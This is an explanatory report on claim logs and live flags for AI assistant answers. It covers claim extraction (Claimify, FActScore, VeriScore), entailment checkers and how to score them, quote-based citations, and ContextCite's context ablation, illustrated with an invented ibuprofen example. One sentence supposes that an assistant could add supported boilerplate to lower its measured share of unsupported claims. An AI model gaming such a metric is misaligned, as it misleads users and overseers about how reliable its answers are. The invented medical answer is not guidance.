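# Logging the sources of an AI assistant's claims and flagging unsupported statements as they appear

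## What a claim log and a live flag are

A claim log is a stored record that links each factual statement in an AI assistant's answer to the text it is based on. It also records the result of an automatic check and what the user saw. A live flag warns the user, before or while they read one of these statements, that no source supports it. The same system produces the flag for the person reading the answer and the log for anyone who later has to work out what the assistant told someone and on what basis.

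In this report, a *claim* is one factual statement that a person can check on its own. A *source* is a document, database record or tool result that the assistant had available or cites. A claim is *supported* when the text of a source is enough to establish it. A supported claim can still be false, because sources can be wrong. The *checker* is the program or model that decides whether a source supports a claim.

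### How an answer comes about

An assistant is built around a large language model, a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). In *Large Language Models*, a textbook chapter, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give the example of a network that takes in "So long and thanks for" and gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. The software samples one token, w_i, from the distribution P(w_i | w_<i), where w_<i is all the text before it. It then appends the token and runs the network again on the longer text. If the text asks who wrote *The Origin of Species*, "Charles" is a likely next token, and once it is appended, "Darwin" becomes likely.

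That loop doesn't attach sources to the text it produces. The network's numerical weights store the association between Darwin and the book without linking it to a document. If the model writes a citation, it samples those tokens the same way as any others.

In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a collection for passages relevant to a question and adds them to the text the language model continues from. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) built a typical pipeline in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. They split Wikipedia into 100-token chunks and put the page title at the start of each. For each question, they retrieved 30 chunks by word matching, re-ranked them with a neural model and gave the top five to the language model. The language model's only other source was what it had retained from training.

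In commercial assistants, the model itself decides whether to search and writes the queries. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, gave the same 1,000 prompts to several models. GPT-5.3-chat searched the web for 140 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. In conversations donated by 613 users, ChatGPT collected an average of about 43 web addresses per prompt when it searched, and its answers cited about 13% of what the searches returned. One paragraph of an answer can therefore draw on cited pages, pages the assistant retrieved but didn't cite, and the model's memory.

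### An invented answer with five claims

The example below is invented, documents included, and is not medical advice. A user who takes lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug, asks whether ibuprofen is all right for a sore knee. The assistant has the ibuprofen label, the user's health record and a hospital leaflet on knee pain, and it answers:

> Ibuprofen can raise blood pressure, according to its label. Your health record shows that your last reading was 148/92 and that ibuprofen can weaken the effect of lisinopril. According to the hospital leaflet, an adult can take up to 4 grams of paracetamol a day for as long as the pain lasts. Three days of ibuprofen are safe for someone on lisinopril.

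The *stated source* in the table is the one the answer names or implies for a claim.

| No. | Claim | Stated source | What the documents contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ibuprofen can raise blood pressure | Label | The label contains it |
| 2 | The user's last reading was 148/92 | Health record | The record contains it |
| 3 | Ibuprofen can weaken the effect of lisinopril | Health record | The label contains it; the record does not |
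| 4 | An adult can take up to 4 grams of paracetamol a day for as long as the pain lasts | Leaflet | The leaflet gives the daily dose and no duration |
| 5 | Three days of ibuprofen are safe for someone on lisinopril | None | Nothing in any of the three |

### Four questions that people confuse

There are four separate questions to ask about a claim: whether it is true, whether some source supports it, whether the stated source supports it, and whether the model used that source. The answer can be yes to any of the first three and no to the next.

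The usual test for support comes from *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021). A statement s is attributable to a source P if an ordinary hearer would affirm the sentence "According to P, s". The test deliberately leaves out truth because judging truth also requires judging the quality of the source. Claim 1 therefore passes even if the label is ten years out of date, while Claim 5 fails but might still be true.

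The test leaves room for judgment. If a paragraph gives George Harrison's date of birth and the release date of his first solo album, a reader can work out that he was 25 when the album came out, and Rashkin and colleagues count that as attributable. It is harder to classify the length of the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy when it comes from adding up the running times of three films, because the reader must already know that those films make up the trilogy.

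Supported claims tend to be more accurate. Amani and colleagues scored the factuality of claims in ChatGPT's answers. Claims that the adjacent citation supported averaged 3.47 out of 5, while claims for which they found no support in any cited or retrieved page averaged 2.84. That gap is a reason to be suspicious of a claim without a source, but it is much too small to treat "unsupported" as meaning "false".

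Claim 3 has support, but the answer credits it to the wrong document. *ProvenanceGuard* (Alvarez, Rajan and colleagues, 2026) calls this failure cross-source conflation. In the paper's example, an assistant attributes a finding about deaths among people taking the drug empagliflozin to "the patient's chart", when it comes from the abstract of a clinical trial. A checker that pools all the documents will pass such a claim. The error matters because a user who believes the lisinopril warning is in the health record may well conclude that a doctor has already considered it.

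Misplaced credit is common. Across the settings that Amani and colleagues examined, 30–46% of claims had support from the citation right after them. Some others had support from a page cited elsewhere in the answer. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, another 14–53% had support only from pages that the search returned but the answer never cited. At least 15–20% had no support that the researchers could find.

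The last question, whether the model used the source, is the hardest. A model that learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany can answer from memory and then cite a retrieved page that happens to agree. The citation is correct even though the page contributed nothing to the answer. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization, and they call a citation "faithful" only if the cited document also had a causal effect on the statement. To test for post-rationalization, they took short phrases from a model's answers, pasted them into documents where they did not belong, and ran the model again. Command R+, which Cohere had trained for retrieval, cited the altered document in 12% of cases when the document was random and in 57% when it was relevant but had not been cited before. The result covers one model from 2024, and nobody verified the test's assumption that the inserted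 text does not disturb how the model reaches its answer.

A more direct method is to remove each document in turn and regenerate the answer. Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, did this for a question about whether two film directors shared a nationality. One of the cited documents had only a weak effect on the output, while seven uncited ones changed it. An unchanged answer doesn't prove that a document had no influence, since removing it can shift the model's probabilities without changing the words that come out. The method also takes a lot of computation. Ten documents require about eleven runs per answer, and Faizan and Alharthi switched the procedure off for their full set of 7,405 questions. A claim log built with an ordinary amount of computation will record which sources could establish a claim, but not what influenced the model.

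### Entailment, contradiction and neutral

Many checkers use natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text entails another, contradicts it, or does neither. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) defined the three labels through instructions to paid workers. Given the caption "Two dogs are running through a field," it follows that there are animals outdoors, so the label for that statement is *entailment*. The statement that some puppies are running to catch a stick might be true, so its label is *neutral*. The statement that the pets are sitting on a couch is definitely false, so its label is *contradiction*.

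In a checker, the source replaces the caption and the claim replaces the second sentence. Only entailment counts as support. Claim 5 is neutral against all three documents. If the drug label had warned against combining the two drugs for any length of time, the verdict would be contradiction, and a reader would presumably want a sterner warning. Claim 4 fits the scheme badly because only half of it follows from the leaflet. *A Comparative Analysis of Faithfulness Metrics and Humans in Citation Evaluation* (2024) handles such cases with three levels of support: full, partial and none.

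People do not always agree on these labels. Bowman and colleagues collected five judgments on each of 56,951 pairs. At least three of the five agreed on 98% of pairs, but all five agreed on only 58%, and agreement was weakest on the neutral label. Those pairs were photo captions, and drug labels are unlikely to be easier to judge.

### How to score a checker

A checker usually produces a score, and someone has to choose the threshold below which it triggers a flag. In *LAAF*, a review of accountability for language models, Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) give the example of an answer with four claims, three of which are supported by a clinical guideline. Its support score of 0.75 is below the threshold of 0.85, so the answer goes to a human for review. A higher threshold yields fewer *misses* (unsupported claims without a warning) but more *false flags* (warnings on supported claims).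 Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues treat the choice of threshold as an accountability decision and want the deployer to record the reasons for it.

Alvarez and colleagues tested their checker on 361 claims from medical answers, with labels that human experts had verified. These counts follow from the rates they published:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims | 138 | 1 (miss) | 139 |
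| Supported claims | 67 (false flags) | 155 | 222 |
| Total | 205 | 156 | 361 |

- **Precision** is the share of flags that are deserved: 138/205, or 0.67.
- **Recall** is the share of unsupported claims that get a flag: 138/139, or 0.99.
- **F1** is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here 0.80.
- **The false-flag rate** is the share of supported claims that get a flag anyway: 67/222, or 0.30.
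- **AUC**, the area under the curve, needs the underlying scores and not just one table. Plot recall against the false-flag rate for every possible threshold and measure the area beneath. It equals the chance that the checker rates a random unsupported claim as more suspect than a random supported one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Precision depends heavily on the *base rate*, the share of an assistant's claims that are unsupported before any checking. In this test it was 38%. With a base rate of 5% and the same recall and false-flag rate, the checker would flag about 50 of every 1,000 claims correctly and about 287 wrongly, and precision would drop to roughly 0.15.

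A precision that looks respectable can also be uninformative. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) reports on checkers for numbers in papers written by AI research agents. It defines precision the other way round, as the share of *accepted* claims that trace to their source. The simplest checker reached 0.69, but about 69% of all the claims were traceable to begin with, and on the held-out sample the checker accepted 87% of the claims it should have rejected.

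### What one log entry contains

A model can make up a citation as easily as anything else it writes. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) therefore calls for the link to a source to be structured data that a program can look up independently. Designs differ in the details. *TRACER* (2026) requires, for every sentence, an identifier for the tool that supplied the evidence, a passage that matches the tool's output character for character, and the type of relation, such as quotation, compression or inference. The store in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) keeps an identifier for each claim, the type of evidence, its location and the status of the check. A finished entry for claim 3 of the invented answer might look like this:

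| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier and time | Answer 0412, claim 3; 14 March 2026, 09:41 |
| Claim | Ibuprofen can weaken the effect of lisinopril |
| Stated source | Health record |
| Supporting source | Ibuprofen label, section on interactions |
| Exact passage | "Ibuprofen may reduce the effect of lisinopril." |
| Relation | Close to quotation |
| Checker | Version 2.3; score 0.94; threshold 0.65 |
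| Verdict | Supported; stated source wrong |
| Source snapshot | Fingerprints of the label and the record |
| Shown to the user | Note beside the claim: "This comes from the drug label" |

A *source snapshot* is a copy of the source as it was when the assistant answered, or a cryptographic fingerprint of that version (a short code that changes if anyone alters the document).

The supporting source and passage would be blank for claim 5. A blank means little unless the entry also lists every document the checker searched. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* applies the same logic to tools. The verifier looks at the cited event to confirm that the assistant called a tool, but must go through all the recorded calls to confirm that it never called one.

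A claim log and a live flag differ from a watermark or an "AI-generated" label, which applies equally to every claim in an answer. Watermarks and labels are forms of what *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, calls content provenance, a record of where a piece of media came from, usually in the C2PA format. A reader who sees such a mark on the ibuprofen answer learns that a machine wrote it, but not that the last of its five claims is unsupported.

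### Who wants these records

Developers want log entries in bulk so that they can tell whether a problem comes from the search or the checker, and whether the last update made things worse. They are rarely a single party. Chaturvedi and colleagues distinguish the providers who supply the model, the integrators who build retrieval and an interface around it, and the deployers who put the resulting system into use. The parts of one entry may therefore start out in different companies' systems.

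A clinician wants the exact text of a patient's conversation with the assistant before the patient leaves. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2026) open *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* with doctors who could never retrieve the ChatGPT exchange behind a patient's bromide poisoning. They propose that users have a right to access their own health conversations with AI. For regulators, they propose combining reports from many users, as is done for drug side effects, because a pattern may not be visible in any single case.

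An injured user needs the log entry for the answer in question and some assurance that the company has not edited it. This requires keeping fully detailed logs for a long time, but those logs also contain the symptoms and diagnoses of users who were never harmed. DeVerna and colleagues accept that wider access exposes sensitive data, and ask that any rule specify who may see which data and under what protections.

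## Splitting an answer into claims that can be checked

The ibuprofen answer has four sentences and five claims, which a human reader identified. A working system needs a program to split every answer into claims before checking them. One sentence often mixes supported and unsupported facts, so the program shouldn't just check whole sentences, even though that would be simpler. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) counted an average of 4.4 facts per sentence in biographies that ChatGPT wrote, and 40% of the sentences contained both kinds.

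### From sentences to claims

*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes a method called Claimify. Claimify takes a question and its answer, splits the answer into sentences, and puts each sentence through three stages, each of which is a prompt to a language model.

In the first stage, selection, the model reads a sentence with five sentences of context on each side and decides whether evidence could show any of it to be true or false. If only part of the sentence qualifies, the model rewrites it to keep that part. For example, in a sentence about an explosion that spins a neutron star to "mind blowing speeds" of up to 600 rotations per second, it removes "mind blowing" but keeps the number. Claimify runs this stage three times and keeps the sentence if it finds something checkable in at least two runs.

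Claimify's next step is disambiguation. Some sentences are unclear because of a word such as "they" or "next year", others because the grammar allows two readings. For example, a sentence saying that AI has advanced renewable energy and agriculture at Company A and Company B could mean both fields at each company or one at each. The language model checks whether a group of readers, given the question and the context, would probably agree on one reading. If they wouldn't, Claimify drops the whole sentence, including any clear parts. It dropped between 2.4% and 5.4% of sentences for this reason, depending on the language model. In a system with live flags, a dropped sentence looks the same as one that passed, so the claim log should record that Claimify could not interpret it.

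The last stage, decomposition, turns what remains into claims that a reader can understand without the rest of the answer. Claimify uses square brackets to mark words it inferred from context, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]." The brackets let anyone reading the log tell the assistant's words from those Claimify added.

Claimify can still let through claims that lack a necessary date. For example, it may accept "The unemployment rate decreased in California" because no phrase in it has two meanings, but nobody can check the claim without knowing what period it covers.

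Splitting must leave numbers, units and dates unchanged, because many errors are in them. Min and colleagues sorted 30 unsupported facts from PerplexityAI, an assistant that searches the web, and a third of them contradicted a single Wikipedia sentence on a detail such as a number, a date or a name. In one biography, a fighter became an American citizen in November 2023, but the correct year was 2020. If the extractor shortens this to "he became an American citizen", the wrong date is lost and the claim passes. A few lines of ordinary code can catch such omissions by checking that every number in the sentence appears in at least one claim.

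Methods disagree more about whether a claim should keep its named source. *MedScore* (Huang, DeLucia and colleagues, 2025) counts a prefix such as "They said" as a defect because it distracts the checker from the fact that follows. The splitter in *CREDENCE* (2026) keeps reporting verbs and names. Its claims led to more accurate verdicts than FActScore-style splitting on all five datasets tested, by 1 to 22 percentage points, though the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reporting verbs. A claim log can keep the stated source without distracting the checker by moving it into its own field. If the extractor deletes "Your health record shows", nobody can discover later that the answer credited the lisinopril warning to the wrong document.

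### A good split and a bad one

A careful extractor would get six claims out of the ibuprofen answer, because the sentence about paracetamol makes two:

| Sentence | Claims | Stated source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ibuprofen can raise blood pressure | Label |
| 2 | The user's last blood pressure reading [before 14 March 2026] was 148/92 [mmHg] | Health record |
| 2 | Ibuprofen can weaken the effect of lisinopril | Health record |
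| 3 | An adult can take up to 4 grams of paracetamol a day | Leaflet |
| 3 | An adult can keep taking up to 4 grams of paracetamol a day for as long as the pain lasts | Leaflet |
| 4 | Three days of ibuprofen are safe for someone on lisinopril | None |

The fifth row repeats the dose because leaving it out could hide an error. If the full dose is harmful over many weeks, the third sentence of the answer is false. A poor extractor might split that sentence into "An adult can take paracetamol for pain" and "An adult can take up to 4 grams of paracetamol a day." Both claims are true and the leaflet supports both, so the user gets no warning that taking the full dose for many weeks could hurt them.

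In practice, splitters sometimes drop a sentence's qualifiers. Huang and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the FActScore prompt and a sentence about what doctors may recommend *if* some tests are rare or uncommon. One resulting claim was "The tests are rare." In *TriQua*, Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026) try to prevent such losses by storing each fact as a structured unit with its qualifiers attached, and they report better verification than with earlier splitting methods.

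### How to judge an extractor

Metropolitansky and Larson propose three tests, including *entailment* and *coverage*. Entailment requires the claims to follow from the original text. Coverage requires them to include the checkable content of the sentence and leave out the rest. The bad paracetamol split passes the entailment test but fails the coverage test because it omits the duration.

Their third test, *decontextualization*, measures whether adding context to a claim would change the verdict, because whether a claim has "enough" context is subjective. A model writes a version c_max of the claim c with as much context as possible, the system searches for evidence for each version, and they compare the two verdicts. For example, suppose John Smith supports government regulations in a podcast about electric vehicles. A search for evidence on "John Smith supports government regulations" could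 return his opposition to regulating AI and make the claim look false, while the fuller version would look true, so the claim needed the context. A claim can mention "the court" without saying which one if a search can only lead to one court.

They deliberately don't reward an extractor for making claims as small as possible, because there is no natural point at which to stop splitting. For example, splitting a sentence about plastic bag bans in California and New York eventually produces the claim "California exists."

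Claimify and earlier methods were run with GPT-4o on 396 answers from Microsoft's Copilot. Two earlier extractors, SAFE and DnD, split nearly everything into claims. Macro F1 here is the average of the F1 scores for checkable and uncheckable pieces of information.

| Method | Claims extracted | Entailed | Coverage, macro F1 | Checkable pieces covered | Context sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
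| Claimify | 12,533 | 99.0% | 83.7% | 87.6% | 80.5% |
| VeriScore | 7,475 | 99.2% | 62.5% | 56.1% | 79.3% |
| SAFE | 24,185 | 96.6% | 57.3% | 87.4% | 78.7% |
| DnD | 29,036 | 89.1% | 56.2% | 92.2% | 78.6% |

Claimify's advantage comes largely from leaving content out during its selection stage. Without that stage, its coverage score falls to 54.4%. The full system still misses about one checkable piece of information in eight, and later stages can't flag a statement that was never extracted as a claim.

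The same two researchers designed the method and the tests. A language model did most of the grading, although the researchers agreed with 97% of its coverage labels in a manual review. Claimify's lead over VeriScore on coverage also shrank to 0.1 percentage points when Mistral Large or DeepSeek-V3 replaced GPT-4o.

### FActScore, VeriScore and what replaced them

FActScore made the single fact the standard unit. For an answer y that splits into a set of facts A_y, the score is the share that a chosen knowledge source C supports:

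f(y) = (number of facts in A_y that C supports) / |A_y|

ChatGPT scored 58% on biographies checked against Wikipedia. This score relies on the assumptions that support is never debatable, that all facts matter equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies because they roughly meet these conditions. Medical answers violate at least the second assumption, because a wrong dose matters more than an error in a minor detail.

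Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) objected in *VeriScore* that such methods try to check everything. For example, SAFE, which reuses FActScore's prompt, produced claims such as "3.2 is a number." VeriScore extracts only descriptions of an event or state "with all necessary modifiers", and uses the neighbouring sentences to work out what pronouns refer to. Human raters preferred SAFE's list of claims in only 26 of 360 comparisons.

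No single method has replaced FActScore and VeriScore. *OpenFActScore* (2025) rebuilt FActScore as open-source software, and *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses VeriScore as its main measure, now run with GPT-5. For extracting claims alone, Claimify is the more careful successor. It is the first step in Microsoft's *VeriTrail*, a research system that traces claims back through several steps of AI processing.

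Claim checking has also had to become faster. Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFastScore*, found that VeriScore needs about 60 model calls and searches to check a 14-sentence answer, which takes around 100 seconds. Few users would wait that long for a warning. The researchers trained a small model to extract and check all the claims in one pass. This made the process 6.6 times faster, but the model missed 15% of VeriScore's claims and gave a different verdict on another 18%.

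### The unit changes the score

The ibuprofen answer is the same in every row of this table. A sentence counts as unsupported if any part of it is, and wrong attributions don't count as unsupported.

| Unit | Unsupported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 2 of 4 | 50% |
| Claim, with the paracetamol sentence whole | 2 of 5 | 40% |
| Claim, with the paracetamol sentence split | 2 of 6 | 33% |

Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, ran the same experiment on a larger scale. They applied seven splitting setups to one fixed set of biographies and got between 20 and 44 claims per biography. The average FActScore ranged from 24.1% to 35.3%.

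That range exaggerates the problem. The lowest score came from a splitter based on grammatical parsing, which turned a mention of civil rights into "Rights are civil." The other six splitters scored between 33.0% and 35.3%, even though one of them produced twice as many claims as another. Checking claims instead of whole sentences can change a result a great deal, but the choice among competent splitters seems to matter less, at least for biographies.

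Wanner and colleagues also point out that when the splitter adds a claim the assistant didn't make, the metric counts it against the assistant. They recommend checking each claim against its original sentence and discarding those that don't follow from it. This removes the added claims, but it can't restore a condition that the splitter left out.

### Statements that are hard to split

Claimify discards a sentence about what regenerative medicine "could" do for transplantation because it is speculation, which makes sense for a forecast. But "Ibuprofen can raise blood pressure" states a known side effect that can be checked against the drug's label. An extractor for health answers has to keep such sentences, including the word "can", because "Ibuprofen raises blood pressure" is a stronger claim.

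VeriScore ignores advice and instructions by design, which leaves out much of what matters in health answers. Huang and colleagues tested it on 300 answers that a model had adapted from doctors' replies on Reddit. VeriScore found no claims in 15% of them and averaged 3.9 claims per answer, against 28.6 for FActScore. Their own method, MedScore, rewrites instructions as statements, keeps the conditions, and averaged 13.6. They then judged every claim from three of the answers by hand, and found that 28 of MedScore's 39 claims were valid, compared with 14 of 75 for FActScore and 9 of 10 for VeriScore. Three answers are very few, but they show the trade-off between extracting more claims and keeping them valid. A system that flags claims live has to turn "Take ibuprofen for three days" into a claim that three days are safe for this user, or the riskiest sentence in the answer will go unchecked.

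A causal link needs a claim of its own, even if that claim is long. If the assistant had written that ibuprofen raised the user's blood pressure to 148/92, splitting this into "Ibuprofen can raise blood pressure" and "The last reading was 148/92" would give two supported claims but lose the claim that ibuprofen caused the reading. Song and colleagues give the example of a statement that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent for later ones, which also can't be split without losing its point.

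*QuanTemp* (2024), a collection of real-world claims about numbers, reports that comparisons are especially hard to check because the checker has to find several quantities and then reason about them together. Splitting the claims helped considerably, but splitting them too finely or too little produced wrong verdicts. A workable compromise is to extract each quantity as its own claim and keep the comparison as another claim.

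Safety boilerplate such as "Ask your doctor before taking any new medicine" contains nothing to verify. If an extractor still turns such lines into five claims that any leaflet supports, the unsupported share of the ibuprofen answer falls from 2 in 6 to 2 in 11, but the answer is no safer. An assistant could also add such lines deliberately to lower that share.

Methods that split an answer into claims can evaluate only what the text contains, as Wanner and colleagues acknowledge. If the assistant had written only that ibuprofen relieves knee pain, every claim would be supported, but the user would never hear about lisinopril. *Generating Literal and Implied Subquestions to Fact-check Complex Claims* goes further for political statements by listing the questions a statement implies as well as those it raises openly. However, its annotators wrote those questions with a professional fact-checker's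 explanation in front of them. A live system has none, so it would need a separate list of what an answer about a given drug must mention.

### How splitting errors affect the verdict

People who inspect the splits find most of them sound. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers reviewed 410 claims and found one that misrepresented the answer and 13 that made no sense alone. In *VetScore* (2026), which checks veterinary answers, 11 of 120 text segments had faulty splits, five of which slightly changed the meaning. Correcting the faulty splits by hand changed the score of the affected segments by 0.07 on average, and by 0.006 across all 120. Such errors have little effect on the averages used to compare assistants, but a condition lost in splitting can still matter to the patient who received that answer.

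It is also unclear how much splitting improves verdicts. *MiniCheck* (2024) found no consistent gain over checking claims whole, at two to four times the cost. *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2025) describes a trade-off between the accuracy that splitting adds and the noise it introduces. But in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), the checker tended to pass compound claims left whole when the evidence covered only one part.

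Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, offer the best explanation for the mixed results. They split 399 Twitter rumours into parts, had annotators mark the evidence for each part, and asked a language model whether the rumours with a settled answer were true. The model's macro F1 was 0.564 without splitting. It rose to 0.627 when the model received correct verdicts on the parts, with each part next to its own evidence. When all the evidence was repeated after every part, the score was 0.587, which was not a reliable improvement on 0.564.

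The correct verdicts had come from people. When a model gave the verdicts instead, the score was 0.596 with matched evidence and 0.434 without it, far below the score without splitting. Akhter and colleagues conclude that a checker should abstain when in doubt, but their figures barely support this. With matched evidence, the model that abstained on 35% of the parts led to a slightly lower score than the one that abstained on 16%.

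Splitting also gives the checker more chances to be wrong. If it wrongly flags 5% of supported claims and its errors are independent, a fully supported sentence with four claims has about a 19% chance (1 − 0.95⁴) of at least one false flag.

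## Linking each claim to a source

After splitting an answer into claims, the system has to link each claim to a text. The assistant can supply the link while it writes, as a citation or a copied quote. Another program can also work it out later by searching for evidence or by removing parts of the input to see which ones affected the claim. Only removal tries to find the text that produced the claim, while the other methods find text that agrees with it.

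### Citations the model writes itself

The simplest method is to number the retrieved documents and tell the model to put a number after each claim. Cohere's Command R+, which Wallat and colleagues tested, works in four steps: it predicts which documents are relevant, predicts which to cite, writes an answer without citations, and then writes one with citations. The method takes little compute, works with almost any model, and lets software reject a number that matches no retrieved document.

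A model without retrieved documents has to produce references from memory. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) cites a test of GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4, all now obsolete, in which the error rate fell from over 70% to under 50% as the models improved.

Real citations can also be attached to the wrong parts of an answer. In an example from Wallat and colleagues, a user asks how long Gabby was in a coma in *The Choice*. The answer has five citations, two for the word "novel" and three for the title, which was already in the question. It has none for "three months", the information the user asked for.

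### Quotes that software can match

A stricter method requires the model to copy a passage word for word after each claim and name the section it came from. Software can then search that section for the passage, and the reader can compare claim and quote without opening another document. But a match proves only that the words are in the source. In the ibuprofen answer, a quote of the leaflet's daily dose would match but wouldn't support taking that dose "for as long as the pain lasts".

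*Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, Johns Hopkins University, 2026) measured how often quotes fall short in this way. The study used four American clinical guidelines, on high blood pressure, cholesterol, diabetes and the prevention of cardiovascular disease. GPT-4o-mini wrote 222 questions, three from each of 74 subsections: a factual lookup, a patient case and a question about counselling a patient. One model chose the relevant sections for every question in advance. Fourteen models then answered from those same sections, so differences in searching could not affect the comparison.

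The researchers put every sentence that contained a clinical claim through three checks:

1. Software checked whether a citation followed the sentence.
2. Software checked whether the quote was in the cited section, ignoring small differences in formatting and allowing an ellipsis.
3. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, saw only the question, the sentence and its matching quotes, and judged whether the quotes supported every point.

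A whole sentence fails if any detail in it is unsupported. The figures below are percentages of all sentences that contain claims.

| Model | Citation | Verbatim quote | Fully supported | After a search for better quotes | With a prompt asking for complete quotes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | 100.0 | 99.1 | 78.3 | 92.8 | 88.6 |
| gpt-5.4 | 99.8 | 98.3 | 75.6 | 92.7 | 88.2 |
| gemini-3.8-flash | 100.0 | 100.0 | 73.5 | 92.2 | 82.7 |
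| deepseek-v4-pro | 98.5 | 97.6 | 72.0 | 92.3 | 82.3 |
| gemini-3.6-flash | 100.0 | 99.8 | 66.8 | 90.0 | 67.9 |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 100.0 | 96.5 | 60.3 | 92.6 | 78.6 |
| deepseek-v4-flash | 98.5 | 97.9 | 59.2 | 91.2 | 68.7 |
| claude-opus-5 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 37.1 | 85.1 | 54.0 |
| claude-sonnet-5 | 95.0 | 94.5 | 36.4 | 86.0 | 46.4 |
| glm-5.2 | 92.1 | 90.2 | 36.3 | 81.6 | 47.7 |
| kimi-k3 | 98.5 | 97.9 | 33.1 | 88.4 | 45.8 |
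| claude-haiku-4.5 | 74.8 | 56.5 | 24.9 | 38.6 | 30.9 |
| glm-4.7-flash | 66.1 | 55.2 | 21.1 | 43.3 | 25.8 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 49.6 | 36.3 | 13.2 | 29.3 | 8.3 |

The four best models fully supported 72–78% of their sentences. Claude Opus 5 gave a verbatim quote for 98.0% of its sentences but fully supported only 37.1%. Nearly all of its other quotes supported part of the sentence. For example, it wrote that a patient should hear about taking low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks' gestation, but the quote gave only the dose and purpose, not when to start. Of its 401 shortfalls, 347 similarly added details missing from the quote, and 40 overstated the strength of a recommendation.

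Sentence length explains some of this, since longer sentences contain more details that need support. More than half of the Opus sentences with quotes had 35 words or more. But GPT-5.4 fully supported 72.1% of its sentences of that length, while Opus fully supported only 28.1%.

The missing evidence was usually in the sections that the model had already read. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash searched those sections for the missing details, it found a passage for 316 of 345 Opus sentences, and software confirmed the wording. This raised the supported share to 85.1%. That figure is probably too high, because only the model that found each passage judged whether it filled the gap.

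The original prompt also asked the models for a *short* quote. Zhang and colleagues changed only that instruction, asking instead for a passage that supported every point. The share of fully supported sentences rose for every model except GPT-4.1-mini, and quotes became about 27% longer. This change is a good place to start for anyone building such a system, though even with it, only 54.0% of Opus's sentences were fully supported.

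The three weakest models mostly failed earlier. GPT-4.1-mini tended to put all its citations at the end of the answer, and the software credited each citation only to the sentence just before it. Crediting each citation to up to five sentences would raise the model's coverage from 49.6% to 86.3%, but then nobody could tell which quote belongs to which claim.

The exact levels depend on the judge. Two of the researchers labelled 70 cases by hand and agreed with DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 91% and 89% of them. With Grok 4.3, a stricter judge, the share of GPT-5.4's sentences with matching quotes that were fully supported fell from 76.9% to 64.1%. Results also varied between runs, and Opus scored about 43% in both repeats. The conditions were favourable because the researchers generated every question from text in the guidelines. A user whose question has no answer in the available documents would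 probably get worse results.

### Searching for evidence afterwards

RARR, a method from 2022, is one of several that search for sources after the answer is written. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) describes these methods as using a second language model to identify relevant sources for the first model's text. RARR also revises statements to match the evidence it finds.

This approach works on any finished answer, even one from a closed model that retrieved nothing. It can also repair a weak link, as the search for better quotes did in the Johns Hopkins study. The drawback is that the evidence had no part in producing the answer. Wallat and colleagues call such citations unfaithful by design. A search of the open web may also find sources that agree with a false claim. The claim log should therefore mark these links as found after the answer was written, and if the second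 system rewrites a claim, the log should keep both versions.

### Removing parts of the context

Suppose an assistant reads that GPT-4 has 1 trillion parameters and then tells a user that GPT-4o does. A search for support finds nothing, because no source contains the claim. It would be more useful to find the sentence that the assistant misread. MIT's *Citation tool offers a new approach to trustworthy AI-generated content* (2024) uses this example to explain ContextCite, which looks for the parts of the context that caused a statement. (The context is everything the model had in front of it, such as retrieved pages.)

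ContextCite works as follows:

1. It splits the context into d pieces, usually sentences.
2. It removes a random selection of them. A list v records the choice, with v_i = 1 if sentence i stays and 0 if it goes.
3. The model computes f(v), the probability of writing the same statement from the shortened context.
4. After at least a few dozen repetitions, ContextCite fits the formula

log(f(v) / (1 − f(v))) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + … + w_d v_d

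The weight w_i estimates how much sentence i contributed. The fitting method, LASSO, pushes most weights to zero because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 repetitions were enough for a context of 98 sentences, of which two mattered.

Regenerating answers, as Faizan and Alharthi do, can miss changes in probability that ContextCite measures directly. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on two small models. With 32 repetitions, it consistently matched or beat alternatives such as reading the model's attention weights. When they planted malicious instructions in the context, ContextCite ranked the planted text as the most influential more than 95% of the time, which makes it promising for investigating a single bad answer.

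This method takes a lot of compute for routine logging, since every claim needs at least 32 extra passes through the model. It also needs the model's probabilities, which the makers of closed models generally don't provide. According to MIT, sentences often depend on each other, so removing one can distort the meaning of the rest.

### Correct citations that the model did not rely on

As in the Berlin example, a model can answer from memory and cite a page that happens to agree. Wallat and colleagues proposed that a citation is faithful only if changing the relevant information in the cited document would change either the statement or the way the model reaches it.

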